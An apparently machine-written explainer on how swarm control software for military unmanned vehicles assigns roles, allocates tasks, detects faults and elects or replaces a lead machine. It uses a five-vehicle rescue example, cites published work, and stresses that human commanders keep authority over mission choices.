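# Swarm control software that assigns roles and a commander within groups of military robots

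## What does it mean for software to assign roles and a commander?

Swarm control software coordinates a group of unmanned vehicles, meaning about three to a few dozen working on one mission. It assigns jobs to the vehicles, and in some designs it also puts one vehicle in charge of coordinating the others. Many writers call any such group a swarm, although some roboticists use the word more narrowly.

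Suppose five vehicles go out to find a patrol that has lost radio contact and bring it water and medical supplies. A and B are small aircraft with cameras. C is a wheeled vehicle carrying the supplies. D, another aircraft, circles high up and relays radio messages between vehicles that the hills cut off from each other. E is an aircraft with a camera and a larger computer. Like A and B, it searches a strip of ground, but it also collects the others' reports and works out their routes. A human operator began by drawing the search area on a map, and directs and watches the group through the software. After half an hour, E flies into a power line.

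Another vehicle now has to take over E's strip, or that strip will go unsearched. A vehicle must also collect the reports and plan the routes, or the group will have to work without a planner. If four vehicles cannot both finish the search and make the delivery before their batteries run down, someone has to choose between the two.

Assigning a strip of ground to a machine is part of assigning roles. A role is a job, such as scout, radio relay or carrier, with a set of permitted actions, and a machine holds it until the software or a person changes it. Task allocation is the calculation that matches machines to jobs. According to Michigan Robotics' *Multi-Robot Systems & Swarms*, a university overview of the field, allocation algorithms fit a robot's capabilities to a mission's needs. That is why C, which has wheels, is a poor candidate for a strip of hillside. Planning falls to the lead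 machine, the vehicle that the software puts in charge of coordinating the others. Some sources call it the leader or even the commander. The choice between searching and delivering concerns the mission, which is what the group is there to achieve.

These decisions can be made separately, though people often treat them as one because in many designs the lead machine also assigns the jobs. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), an overview for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes an arrangement in which a person supplies the goals and the places of interest, and one robot then picks a job for each of the others and computes their paths. In other designs, vehicles can bid for jobs in an auction that no single machine runs, or identical vehicles can follow a leader in formation without any of them having a special job. An operator can also shift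 the search area five kilometres north while every vehicle keeps its role and E keeps its post. The rules for changing each can therefore differ. A designer might let the software hand E's strip to B at once, allow a new lead machine only after the others have agreed on it, and leave the choice between search and delivery to a person.

The machines choose a new leader through leader election, a procedure in which they exchange messages to agree on one. This is fairly easy if E has been destroyed and the other four are in radio contact. It is harder if E has not crashed but has flown behind a ridge with A, and the two can no longer reach B, C and D. A break in communications that splits a group in this way is called a partition. If B, C and D now choose D while E continues to lead, the group has a split command, in which two machines each act as its leader, and C may receive two different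 routes when the link returns. Many distributed computer systems guard against this with a quorum, the number of members that must agree before a decision takes effect. If the quorum is three of the five, B, C and D can choose a leader, while E and A cannot. A simple majority gives less protection against a Byzantine fault, in which a machine sends false or contradictory messages instead of falling silent. For example, E might report its strip as finished to A and as untouched to B.

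### What a lead machine may do

NATO, the European Union and the United Nations define command as the authority vested in "an individual of the armed forces" to direct, coordinate and control military forces (quoted in Ekelhof and Persi Paoli). The human commander is the person who holds that authority over the mission. A lead machine cannot be a commander in this sense, no matter how much of the planning it does.

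Ekelhof and Persi Paoli themselves suggest that once people have set the objectives and launched the group, one could argue that the swarm exercises tactical control over its own elements. Tactical control is the detailed, usually local direction of movements needed to finish a task, which fairly describes what E did. But the military definitions treat control, like command, as an authority that a commander exercises and can delegate to other officers, and E held no such authority. An officer who receives delegated authority also gets some freedom to interpret the commander's intent, while E could take only the actions that its designers and operator permitted.

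Those permissions can be narrow or wide. A designer can grant or withhold each of these separately:

- merging sensor data, so that sightings from A, B and E's own camera end up on one map and two reports of the same footprints count once;
- planning routes, so that C goes round a flooded track that B has photographed;
- reassigning roles, for instance turning B from a scout into a relay when D's battery runs low;
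- releasing a task, which means letting a planned job begin, such as C's supply run once a scout has found the patrol.

A bad map or route can ruin a mission, but reassigning a role also gives a machine permissions it did not have before. Releasing a task may start something that is hard to call back. For actions like these, the software can require a countersignature, which is an operator's cryptographic approval, before a proposed change takes effect. It might require one before C departs but not for each change in C's route.

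*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), gives three reasons to keep a human operator even when the robots coordinate well. An operator can notice where the automation falls short, can know things the robots have no access to, and can tell them when the goals change. For example, headquarters might learn that a passing lorry has picked up the missing patrol, which no camera in the group would show.

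### Four ways of organising a group

E's post existed only because somebody had designed the group around a central planner. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the think tank Center for a New American Security, made the general case for swarms in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm* (2014). His *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) set out four models, from most to least centralised.

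Under central control, every vehicle sends its information to one planner, which then gives each vehicle its task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, where all coordination passes through the tower and the pilots do the flying. Central control can produce a good plan quickly, but it needs enough radio capacity to bring all the data to one place and send instructions back out. It also makes the whole group dependent on one planner. Designers can reduce that risk with a rule for choosing a successor, such as the aircraft flying highest, provided that the successor has the equipment to lead.

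In a hierarchy, squad leaders each direct a few vehicles and take instructions from a controller above them. Five vehicles are barely enough for this, but twenty could form four squads, each with a leader and four followers. Local leaders can react faster and cope better when the radio fails, though every order has to pass down through the layers, and the delay grows with the size of the group. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the arrangement therefore works particularly well in small groups, citing a single anonymous interview.

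A group that works by agreement among equals has no lead machine. The vehicles exchange messages until they converge on a solution by voting or by auction. After the loss of a scout, A, B and D might each estimate the effort needed to cover the empty strip, and the vehicle with the lowest estimate takes it. Scharre suggests this method for groups whose radio links carry little data. It can be slow, since the vehicles may need several rounds of messages to settle on the best answer.

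In the most decentralised form, the machines coordinate by following local rules for reacting to their neighbours, and no machine has a plan for the whole group. In *Designing for Doctrine*, the US Air Force engineer Thomas Enloe recommends such rules for military aircraft, borrowed from a well-known computer model of flocking birds: avoid collisions, control your velocity and stay near the others. Small changes in such rules can alter how the whole group behaves. In a model of animal groups that Kolling and colleagues describe, each individual moves away from neighbours within one distance, lines up with those within a second and moves towards those within a third. Depending on these distances and the starting positions, the group settles into one of four patterns, including a circling ring. If the machines coordinate only by observing each other, there are no messages between them to jam.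 But it is hard to predict what such a group will do, and harder still to make it do something specific, such as make a delivery to one patrol.

A central planner tends to find a good overall plan sooner, but a vehicle that follows its own rules reacts sooner to what is in front of it because it doesn't have to message the planner and wait for a reply.

The classification is not settled. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also list four "control architectures", but theirs are centralised, hierarchical, ensemble-level (the operator broadcasts an order to the whole group and each robot works out how to carry it out) and behavioural (the operator picks from a library of pre-programmed behaviours). They treat voting, auctions and emergence separately, as ways for robots to coordinate after receiving orders. Their list classifies groups by how orders reach the robots, while Scharre's classifies them by how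 the robots coordinate with one another, which makes his more useful for determining who leads. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also ranked their architectures for resilience, predictability, speed and other qualities, and found that none was best on all of them. They based the ranking on published work, 21 interviews and a focus group, not on trials.

According to both works, real systems will probably mix the forms. E could plan the routes while each aircraft follows local rules to avoid collisions and an auction fills any vacant role. Scharre adds that the best swarm would adapt its arrangement to conditions, planning centrally while the radio works and locally when it does not.

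Kolling and colleagues reserve the word "swarm" for robots that coordinate through local rules. They contrast swarms with other multi-robot systems, which have explicit goals, form plans and can take on different roles. By that definition, software that names a scout, a carrier and a leader does not control a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use a broader definition, which covers any robots that coordinate their actions towards a common goal. Military writers and manufacturers mostly follow the broader usage.

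### Why armies want it

Even the smallest drones can need up to six people to control and maintain them unless they fly a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article from *The Economist* published in The Straits Times. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping a large aircraft such as the American Predator in the air for 24 hours takes 168 people. Mukhina (2026) writes in *One pilot, five bombers* that Ukraine is short of soldiers and is therefore building drones and ground robots that let one operator run several at a time. The Pentagon also wants "a single operator to command a mixed fleet", according to a statement quoted in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Software that does this is an orchestrator, which turns an operator's order into assignments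 for vehicles of different makes.

A supply mission shows how software might save labor. *Multi-drone control* (2026), published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and the software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click and steers by hand only in the last minutes. The ministry says the technology doubled one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month, but it gives no delivery counts and does not say what else changed that month. Its description also does not mention roles or a lead machine, so it is better evidence of the demand than of the full technique. Some of the six people in the *Economist* figure also do maintenance, which allocation software will not take over.

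Jamming is the other reason. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* describes how interference drowns out the signal between a drone and its pilot. Some drones respond by flying back to the last place where they had a stable signal. One Ukrainian unit exploited this by switching its jammer on and off, so that a Russian drone flew back and forth until it ran out of fuel. The unit has also spoofed drones, sending them false commands while posing as their operator. A group that can reassign its own jobs does not have to stop or turn back whenever the operator's signal fades.

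However, the software depends on links of its own. Bids, votes and a lead machine's instructions mostly travel by radio, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list jamming, spoofing and hacking among the dangers to messages between robots. Enloe makes the same point against designs in which every drone needs constant updates from the rest. Jamming is therefore both a reason to want this software and one of the most likely ways to break it. An operator's approval should be cryptographically authenticated because a group that accepts any plausible command will also accept spoofed commands from the enemy.

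### Why a light show is something else

At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in formation, a record at the time. An external computer commanded every drone along a pre-planned path, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that the drones had no decision-making autonomy. No drone led the others, and software had no roles to assign during the flight because choreographers had fixed each drone's place before take-off. A drone that dropped out would leave a gap in the picture.

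E received reports and changed the plan because of them, whereas the show's computer only corrects positions against a script. Enloe describes such shows as centralised execution. The military objection, as Enloe puts it, is that nobody can give such a formation a mission and leave it to work out the steps.

Some cases are less clear. At a Chinese show in 2017 with 1,108 drones, units that fell out of step reportedly landed by themselves. Each handled its own failure, but no other drone took over its job. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that, unless one knows the algorithms, it can be hard to tell a swarm or a team from a large number of drones that do not cooperate. Film of many machines moving in good order is therefore weak evidence that software assigned their roles, and it does not show what they would do if the lead machine crashed.

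## How does the software decide which machine does which job?

Most allocation software starts with a table of scores, with a row for each vehicle and a column for each job. Each score estimates how well that vehicle would do that job. The software then searches for the one-to-one pairing of vehicles and jobs with the highest total score.

Game theorists and operations researchers had long studied this assignment problem as a way of placing workers in jobs. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, showed that many robot teams face the same problem. Their score, which they call utility, is the expected quality of the work minus its expected cost. It is zero if the vehicle cannot do the job or if the cost would outweigh the quality. Let U(i, j) be the utility of vehicle i in job j, and w(j) the priority of job j. Let x(i, j) be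 1 if vehicle i gets job j and 0 if it does not. The software chooses the x values that maximise

Σ w(j) · U(i, j) · x(i, j)

summed over all vehicles and jobs, while the x values for any one vehicle, or any one job, add up to no more than 1.

Suppose the group searching for the lost patrol loses D as well as E. A, B and C now have three jobs to fill: scout, relay and carry. A has a better radio than B, C can scout only from the tracks, and neither aircraft can lift much. With all three priorities set at 1, the scores might be:

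| | Scout | Relay | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The best assignment makes A the relay (8), B the scout (8) and C the carrier (6), for a total of 22. The obvious method, taking the highest score first, totals only 18 because it makes A the scout (9) and C the carrier (6), which leaves B as a poor relay (3). A outscores B by only one point as a scout but by five as a relay.

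Computer scientists call the first method greedy. It always achieves at least half the best possible total, and Gerkey and Matarić cite anecdotal evidence that it works extremely well on typical robot problems. Several of the systems they analysed use it.

If A is removed, the best total for B and C is 14, with B scouting, C carrying supplies and nobody relaying. If the rules require a relay, the best total falls to 12. B still scouts, but C parks on high ground as the relay, so the patrol doesn't get its water. The rules about which jobs may stay empty therefore matter as much as the scores, which are the same in both cases.

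### Harder versions of the problem

Gerkey and Matarić classify allocation problems by three properties: whether a robot can do one job at a time or several, whether a job needs one robot or several, and whether the software assigns jobs only for the present or makes a schedule. These properties give eight combinations, and the three-vehicle example belongs to the easiest. A computer can quickly find an exact solution for that combination, but not for most of the others.

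If vehicles A and B have ten strips of ground to search between them, for instance, the software must decide which vehicle searches each strip and in what order. Such scheduling problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case without the computing time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Gerkey and Matarić suggest a compromise in which the software solves the first batch of assignments exactly, then gives each remaining task to the most suitable vehicle as vehicles come free.

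Tasks that need several vehicles at once, such as lifting a heavy load, are also difficult because the software has to score teams, and a team's score need not be the sum of its members' scores. Five vehicles can form 31 teams, and twenty can form more than a million. Airlines solve the same mathematical problem when they schedule crews, and approximate methods from that field often find good solutions. Designers can also reduce the number of teams to score by ruling out those whose members are too far apart.

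In 2004, few robots did several tasks at once because most could do little except move. Sensing and computing were the exceptions, and E did both when it searched a strip while planning the others' routes.

The classification assumes that tasks are independent, but in the rescue mission they are not. C's supply run cannot start until a scout has found the patrol. A relay is worth a great deal when hills separate the other vehicles and almost nothing when they are side by side. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* covers constraints between tasks and scores that depend on one another, which the older classification does not. In practice, designers often treat a changing mission as a series of simple assignment problems and solve a new one whenever the scores change. The table above would therefore be valid for perhaps a few minutes.

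### One computer with all the scores

The mathematician Harold Kuhn published the standard exact solution, the Hungarian method, in 1955. It works by asking what each assignment would lose. For each vehicle, subtract every score from that vehicle's highest score:

| | Scout | Relay | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A and B both have their zero under scout, so they cannot both have their best job, and the relay column has no zero. The software next subtracts the smallest number in each column from every number in that column. Only the relay column changes, from 1, 5, 2 to 0, 4, 1. The software can now pick one zero in every row without using any column twice, which assigns A to relay, B to scout and C to carry.

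This assignment scores 22, the highest total possible for a complete assignment. The three vehicles' highest scores add up to 23, but one vehicle has to relay, and each would score at least one point lower relaying than in its best job.

Larger tables often need more steps. If the algorithm still can't choose a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and column, it covers all the zeros with as few rows and columns as possible and finds the smallest uncovered number. It subtracts that number from every uncovered entry and adds it to every entry where a covered row crosses a covered column. This creates new zeros without changing which assignment is best. The algorithm repeats these steps until it can choose such a set.

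A standard way to handle the loss of A is to add an imaginary vehicle that scores zero in every job. Whichever job it receives stays empty. To make the relay job compulsory, the programmer gives the imaginary vehicle a huge negative score for it.

The computing time grows with the number of vehicles multiplied by the square of the number of jobs. Gerkey and Matarić ran the method on a 700-megahertz Pentium III, already an old processor in 2004, and solved problems with tens of robots and tasks in under a millisecond. Problems with 300 of each took less than a second. A group of a few dozen vehicles therefore doesn't need to accept a worse plan to save computing time.

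Radio load and dependence on one planner are better reasons to avoid central control. Vehicles can avoid depending on one planner if each broadcasts its scores and all run the same calculation. Gerkey and Matarić thought broadcasting was probably the better choice for groups of fewer than about 200 robots. It works only if every vehicle has the same table of scores. If vehicle B misses vehicle A's latest broadcast, A and B may each compute a valid assignment and both take the scout role.

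### Selling jobs to the highest bidder

An auction can assign jobs without any one machine knowing how well every robot could do every job. Most robot auctions descend from the Contract Net, a protocol that the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980 for sharing work among networked computers. A machine with a job to assign announces the job and its requirements. The others estimate how well they could do it and reply with bids. After a deadline, the announcer awards the job to the best bidder, which carries it out and reports back.

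If the machines auction jobs one at a time, the total depends on the order, and the procedure doesn't include a way to choose a good one. If the scout's job comes first, A wins it with 9. C then wins the relay job with 4 against B's 3, which leaves B to carry at 2. The total is 15, even worse than the greedy result. If the relay job comes up before the scout's, A wins it with 8, B becomes the scout, C carries, and the total is 22.

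MURDOCH, an auction system that Gerkey and Matarić built, gives each new task to the fittest free robot, which then keeps it. In the worst case, the total fitness of these assignments is a third of what a planner that knew every task in advance could have achieved. No method can guarantee more if tasks arrive without warning and robots cannot change jobs. Systems that allow reassignment can do better.

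Adding prices can remove the dependence on order. Suppose every job starts at a price of zero, and each vehicle bids for the job that offers it the most profit, meaning its score minus the price. A and B both bid for the scout's job, which raises its price. When the price passes 1, the relay's job offers A more profit, so A switches. B stays because it would switch only if the price passed 5. C bids for the carrier's job throughout. Each vehicle is now bidding for a different job, and the total is 22.

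Economists call this an equilibrium, and Gerkey and Matarić use a classical theorem to explain why its assignment is the best one. Each bid has to raise the price by some minimum step. A small step means many rounds of bidding, but a large one can lead to a slightly worse assignment.

Auctions usually need far fewer messages than sending every score to one place, but a bid reflects a vehicle's situation only at the moment it was sent. Vehicle A may win the relay job because of its position and then drift behind a hill, and it keeps the job unless the auction is held again. The auctioneer must also survive long enough to announce the winner, although any machine can be the auctioneer for any job.

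### Agreeing on the winners without an auctioneer

Choi, Brunet and How (2009) removed the auctioneer in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. Their consensus-based bundle algorithm alternates between two phases. Each vehicle first chooses a list of jobs for itself, then settles any overlaps by communicating with its neighbours.

In the first phase, each vehicle builds its list of jobs, called a bundle. It calculates how much each available job would add to its total, given the jobs already on the list. It then adds the most valuable job for which its bid beats the highest bid it has received. It repeats this until the list is full or it cannot win any of the remaining jobs.

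In the second phase, the vehicles exchange records with neighbours in radio range. A record lists the highest known bid for each job, who made it and how recent the information is. Higher bids replace lower ones and spread from neighbour to neighbour through the group. When a vehicle learns that it has been outbid for a job, it removes that job from its list, along with every job it added afterwards. Suppose B has chosen strips 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and another aircraft outbids it for strip 2. B also has to drop strip 3, because it calculated that bid on the assumption that it would start from the far end of strip 2. The vehicles then repeat both phases until no record changes.

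In the three-vehicle example, each list holds only one job. A bids 9 to scout, B bids 8 to scout, and C bids 6 to carry. Once A's bid reaches B, B drops its own bid to scout and becomes the relay. The total score is 18, the same as taking the highest score first. Under the conditions of the proof, the algorithm reaches the same assignment that a central greedy planner would.

Choi and colleagues proved that the vehicles will settle on an assignment with no duplicates, worth at least half the best possible total. In the example, that guarantees only 11 of a possible 22 points. The proof requires the radio network to stay connected while the vehicles agree. It also requires the scores to show diminishing returns, which means that a job never becomes more valuable to a vehicle because the vehicle has taken on another one. For the half-value guarantee, the vehicles must also work from the same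 accurate picture of the situation.

Searching usually meets the last condition, since a fourth strip is worth less to an aircraft whose battery will be nearly flat by then. Collecting water at one point and delivering it to another does not, because the delivery job is worthless to a vehicle that hasn't also taken the collection job. When jobs are scored this way, vehicles can keep outbidding one another and never agree on who does what. A designer can avoid this by treating collection and delivery as a single job.

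Choi and colleagues showed that vehicles with inconsistent pictures of the situation still reach a conflict-free assignment, because they compare bids and do not need to agree on the reasons behind them. If vehicle A has out-of-date information and believes the patrol is to the east, while vehicle B believes it is to the west, they will not both take the same job, though the wrong vehicle may get it. If the group splits into two parts that cannot communicate, however, each part will reach its own agreement, and both may appoint a scout for the same strip.

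The original algorithm also has the vehicles synchronize their exchanges of records, which is awkward with real radios. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extends a version without synchronized communication to suit real-time use. In other designs, a machine's claim on a job expires unless the machine keeps renewing it.

The three methods compare as follows.

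| | Hungarian method in one place | Auction, one job at a time | Consensus-based bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in the example | 22 | 15, 18 or 22, depending on the order | 18 |
| Worst case, as a share of the best total | All of it | A third, if jobs arrive unannounced and nobody can switch | Half, if the conditions hold |
| Computation | One machine solves the whole table | Each bidder scores one job, and the auctioneer compares the bids | Each vehicle rebuilds its own list every round |
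| Messages | Every vehicle's score for every job | About one bid per vehicle for each job | Repeated exchanges between neighbours, and more of them when the group is spread out |
| Out-of-date information | The best plan for a situation that has passed | An award stands after the reason for it has gone | No duplicates once bids have spread, but perhaps the wrong winner |

For a small group in good radio contact, the other methods are unlikely to improve on the Hungarian method, which finds the assignment with the best total score in negligible time. They are worth considering because military users expect to work with poor radio contact.

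### When jobs change hands

A machine keeps its job until a change in circumstances makes the assignment unsuitable. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on who should approve reassignments, gives two typical examples: a delivery robot whose battery is running down moves to low-power patrol, and a heavy lifter that has reached its payload limit becomes an observer. In *Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations* (Bychkov, 2026), a new task or stalled progress on an old one triggers a new plan. Vehicles bid for tasks such as covering ground, checking a sighting, delivery and relaying, with no central arbiter. This design is theoretical and has not been flown.

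Damage can be harder to detect than a low battery, because a vehicle with a slipping wheel may go on reporting that everything is normal. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Cline, Macaranas and Farzan, 2026) describes software that tracks how much of its task each robot has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. A filter predicts the next reading from the previous ones. The software counts a warning if the actual reading is too far from the prediction or if progress stops. It labels the robot suspect after several warnings in a row, and faulty after a longer run.

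Waiting for three warnings in a row reduces false alarms. If random noise sets off a warning 5 per cent of the time, and the warnings are independent, three in a row will happen by chance about once in 8,000 times. At ten readings a second, waiting adds a delay of at least two-tenths of a second.

A robot suspected of a fault can keep its job, but the software adds a penalty to its assignments so that a healthy substitute will replace it if one is available. Only a confirmed fault can bar it from a task completely. Removing it on the first suspicion could leave a job empty because of a bad sensor reading.

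#### Why groups switch back and forth

Frequent recalculation can make machines swap jobs repeatedly. Suppose A and B are searching two strips, and the software puts the total at 14.0 with A in the north and 14.1 with A in the south. A gust of wind or a small position error can reverse the order. If the software always picks the higher total, each decision is correct by the numbers available at the time, but the two aircraft may keep swapping strips, using up their batteries while neither strip gets searched.

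Robot football teams faced this problem early because they typically reconsider their roles about ten times a second. Gerkey and Matarić report that one team allowed two players to swap roles only if the swap would benefit both. This rule does not always produce the best assignment of roles.

A more general remedy is a penalty for switching. Cline and colleagues add up the changes between the previous assignment and the new one, multiply the sum by a constant λ (lambda) and count the result against the new assignment. Moving one vehicle to another job changes two entries in the table, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. A swap between two vehicles changes four entries, so the software swaps A and B only if the improvement exceeds 4λ. With λ at 0.1, the threshold is 0.4, and an apparent gain of 0.1 is too small to cause a swap.

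Setting the penalty λ too high also does harm. If the group had started with the greedy assignment, worth 18, swapping A and B would produce the best assignment and gain 4 points. With λ above 1, that swap would never happen, and B would remain a bad relay for the rest of the mission. Ideally the penalty would reflect the flying time and battery each switch uses, but these differ for every pair of jobs, so a single constant is only a rough approximation.

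Cline and colleagues tested their design in simulation with four robots of different capabilities and three tasks. They introduced noisy measurements, slipping wheels, lost communications and a robot that abandoned its task. The software detected the noise and slippage promptly, and the group kept completing tasks with few reassignments. Lost communications were harder to handle, because when no readings arrive, the filter's uncertainty grows until the software stops declaring new faults. Outages lasting tens of readings, or a few seconds at ten readings a second, delayed detection substantially. In the standard set-up, only one of the three tasks had a qualified spare robot, so no allocation method could have replaced a lost specialist on the other two.

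#### Larger fleets and real robots

*HECTOR* (2026) describes a system for much larger mixed fleets, in which one task alone occupied 22 robots. New tasks arrived in batches, leaving up to five unassigned at a time, and the software assigned them all within 15 seconds. The fleet formed 49 smaller teams during the run, and robots left one team to join another. The operator could also intervene, for instance by sending a particular robot to help a team that was exploring. Response times averaged 29 seconds for deliveries and 46 for surveillance. Local planning took half a second or less, so calculation evidently accounted for very little of the wait.

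*Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) reports a test in which four real robots shared twelve tasks. Each robot could take on two tasks at a time, and only some were equipped for one of the two types of task. None attempted a task it was not equipped for. In a second test, a person told the system about a new obstacle and then about a new task, and the software changed the assignments and routes while the robots were moving. This is evidence that reassignment works outside a simulator, but it is less informative about damage or jamming because the robots did not have to detect either change themselves.

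Some newer systems learn an allocation policy from training examples instead of solving each assignment from scratch. Such a policy can perform worse when conditions differ from the training data, according to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (2026). The paper's examples include changes in how often tasks arrive, how many robots are available and how difficult travel is. A military mission is likely to change all three at once.

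### Who sets the scores?

All of these methods take the scores as given, and their guarantees apply only to the total score. If B's score of 8 as a scout should have been a 4, the Hungarian method will find the assignment with the best total based on the 8, which may not be the best assignment with the correct score.

Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Robot-Task Suitability in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, compared ten formulas for scoring how well simulated construction robots, such as cranes, excavators and delivery vehicles, suited eight kinds of task. Some formulas checked whether a robot met each requirement, while others measured how closely its profile resembled the task's. Given identical inputs, the formulas often ranked different robots first. Agreement on the top robot was highest for lifting, where the crane was the natural choice, at 43 per cent. It was 38 per cent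 for deliveries and only 18.5 per cent for bricklaying, which several kinds of robot could plausibly do.

Some formulas also behaved in ways no commander would intend. The resemblance measures lowered a robot's score for having equipment the task did not need, so fitting C with a thermal camera would reduce its score as a carrier. Two of these measures usually lowered a robot's score when the task became easier. The strictest rule-based formula avoided these faults but ruled out every robot for every assembly task. Weiner and Korpan also tried a language model as the scorer, but rewording a task description often changed its first choice.

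The robots never carried out the tasks, so the study cannot show which formula is right, but it does show that choosing a formula already decides some of the assignments. The results were also sensitive to errors in the robots' listed capabilities. When the researchers altered those by up to 20 per cent, one resemblance measure kept the same top robot for only 65 per cent of tasks, even though its scores barely changed.

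Software cannot use equipment scores to choose between identical machines. *Formation of Control Structures in Static Swarms* (Karpov and Karpova, 2015) assigns roles by position in the communication network instead. The robot with the most neighbours is the candidate for control centre, the robots next to it analyse information, and those at the edge act as sensors. This method has no table of scores, but it still relies on a designer's judgement that being well connected qualifies a machine for the central role.

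Even a sensible formula has to combine different considerations into one number. In an example from Gerkey and Matarić, one robot does a task with quality 20 at cost 10, and another does it with quality 15 at cost 5. Both have a utility of 10, so the software ranks them equally. A human commander might prefer the second robot, for instance if the cost is battery power that the group will need to get home. Factors missing from the formula don't affect the choice. If noise is left out, the software may send the loudest aircraft over a patrol that is trying to stay hidden.

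The priorities w(j) have the most direct effect on the mission. Bychkov includes a constant to rank the operator's tasks above those the vehicles discover themselves, so that a stream of new sightings cannot crowd out the original order. In the three-vehicle example, while all three vehicles are working, A relays, B scouts and C carries whether the relay job's priority is 1 or 2. But once A is lost, with B scouting, C adds 6 points as a carrier or 4 times the relay's priority as a relay, so any priority above 1.5 turns C into a relay and leaves the patrol without water.

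If no vehicle failed, an engineer could run that group many times without seeing the setting have any effect. The setting controls the choice between keeping the group in contact and delivering the supplies. The human commander should make that choice, but may never have seen the setting.

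## How does a group choose a lead machine and replace one that is lost?

When E hits the power line, the other four vehicles lose their planner but receive no direct signal of the loss. They have to detect it and choose a successor. They also have to make sure that E stops giving orders if it turns out to be still flying.

A designer can name the lead machine before launch, load a fixed order of succession, or have the machines elect a leader in the field. Many systems combine these methods. *A Bio-Inspired Leader-based Energy Management System for Drone Fleets* (Napoli, Celesti and colleagues, 2025) starts with the lowest-numbered drones as leaders and uses elections for later changes.

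Naming a leader in advance suits a group in which only one machine has the equipment to lead. In *LAEI* (2026), a mothership coordinates the drones. If a drone drops out, the mothership scatters sample points around the original target area and sorts them into as many clusters as there are drones left. It then sends one drone to each cluster, keeping the total flying distance as short as possible. This procedure runs on the mothership, so it cannot replace the mothership if that is lost.

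A succession list (E, then D, then B) needs no vote, but it only works if all the machines agree on whether E is lost. If B alone loses contact with E, B will start following D while the others still follow E. The list can also go out of date, since D may have almost no battery left when its turn comes. An election can use current information, but it takes time and radio messages.

Replacing a leader is easiest when it can arrange its own replacement, which a leader that crashes cannot do. *Decentralized Simultaneous Multi-target Exploration* (2015) describes a group of robots whose leader calls the election itself. The leader collects replies for 2(N − 1) steps, where N is the number of robots, because a message may need that long to reach the farthest robot and return an answer. The robot with the shortest remaining path wins, and the old leader stays in charge until it has picked the winner.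 Five robots would need eight steps to collect the replies, then have no leader for at most four steps while the announcement travels.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

In most designs, the lead machine sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. Every other machine restarts a timer when a heartbeat arrives and treats the leader as lost if the timer runs out.

Heartbeats from the other machines serve the same purpose. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), the coordination software removes a drone from the roster when its heartbeats stop and divides its search area among the healthy drones. A damaged drone that can still transmit reports its condition, and the software may give it a less critical job, such as relaying messages from high altitude.

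The time a group spends without a leader has two parts, which *Dynamic Tuning of Election Parameters for Timely Leader Failover* (2025) calls detection time and election time. Both can be very short in a data centre. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014), which presents the election method Raft, gives 150 to 300 milliseconds as an example timeout for servers. In tests reported in *PoHAR* (2026), small groups of pollution sensors using Raft had a new leader about three to six seconds after the old one failed. An aircraft flying at 15 metres a second would cover 45 to 90 metres in that time.

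As with warnings of a faulty robot, a shorter wait speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. Suppose E sends a heartbeat every second and the others treat it as lost after three misses in a row. If the radio loses 20 per cent of messages at random, each follower will wrongly conclude that E is lost about once every two and a half minutes, and at 40 per cent, about every 24 seconds. Waiting for five misses at 40 per cent loss brings the interval back to more than two and a half minutes, but a real crash then takes two seconds longer to detect. *BALLAST* (2025) describes the same trade-off in computer networks, where operators often lengthen the timeout to keep the system stable, which slows every later recovery.

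A timeout cannot show whether a silent leader has crashed. Hector Garcia-Molina's 1982 paper, *Elections in a Distributed Computing System*, requires that working machines never recognise different leaders, and that the group eventually get a leader if no further failures interfere. It proves that no procedure can meet both requirements if messages may go missing or machines may pause. If the leader has crashed, the others must elect a successor to meet the second requirement. If it is working but slow, jammed or behind a hill, electing a successor violates the first. The others receive nothing in any of these cases, so they cannot tell which one they are in. Sending the leader a question doesn't help, because the question and the answer would have to use the same link.

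### The bully algorithm

If messages always arrive within a known time T and machines never pause, silence does prove that a machine has failed. Garcia-Molina devised the bully algorithm for these conditions, naming it for the way the machine with the highest number forces the rest to accept it as leader. For example, a group might have five vehicles, numbered from A = 1 to E = 5, of which E has crashed.

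1. B's timer runs out first. B asks every vehicle with a higher number, C, D and E, whether it is working.
2. C and D answer, so B gives up its bid and waits for a new leader to announce itself. If none does, B will start again.
3. D's timer runs out. D has only E to ask. When T passes without an answer, D treats E as failed.
4. D orders A, B and C to halt. Each drops its current work and records that an election is under way.
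5. D announces that it is the leader. A vehicle accepts this only if the last halt order it received also came from D.
6. D hands out the new assignments, and work resumes.

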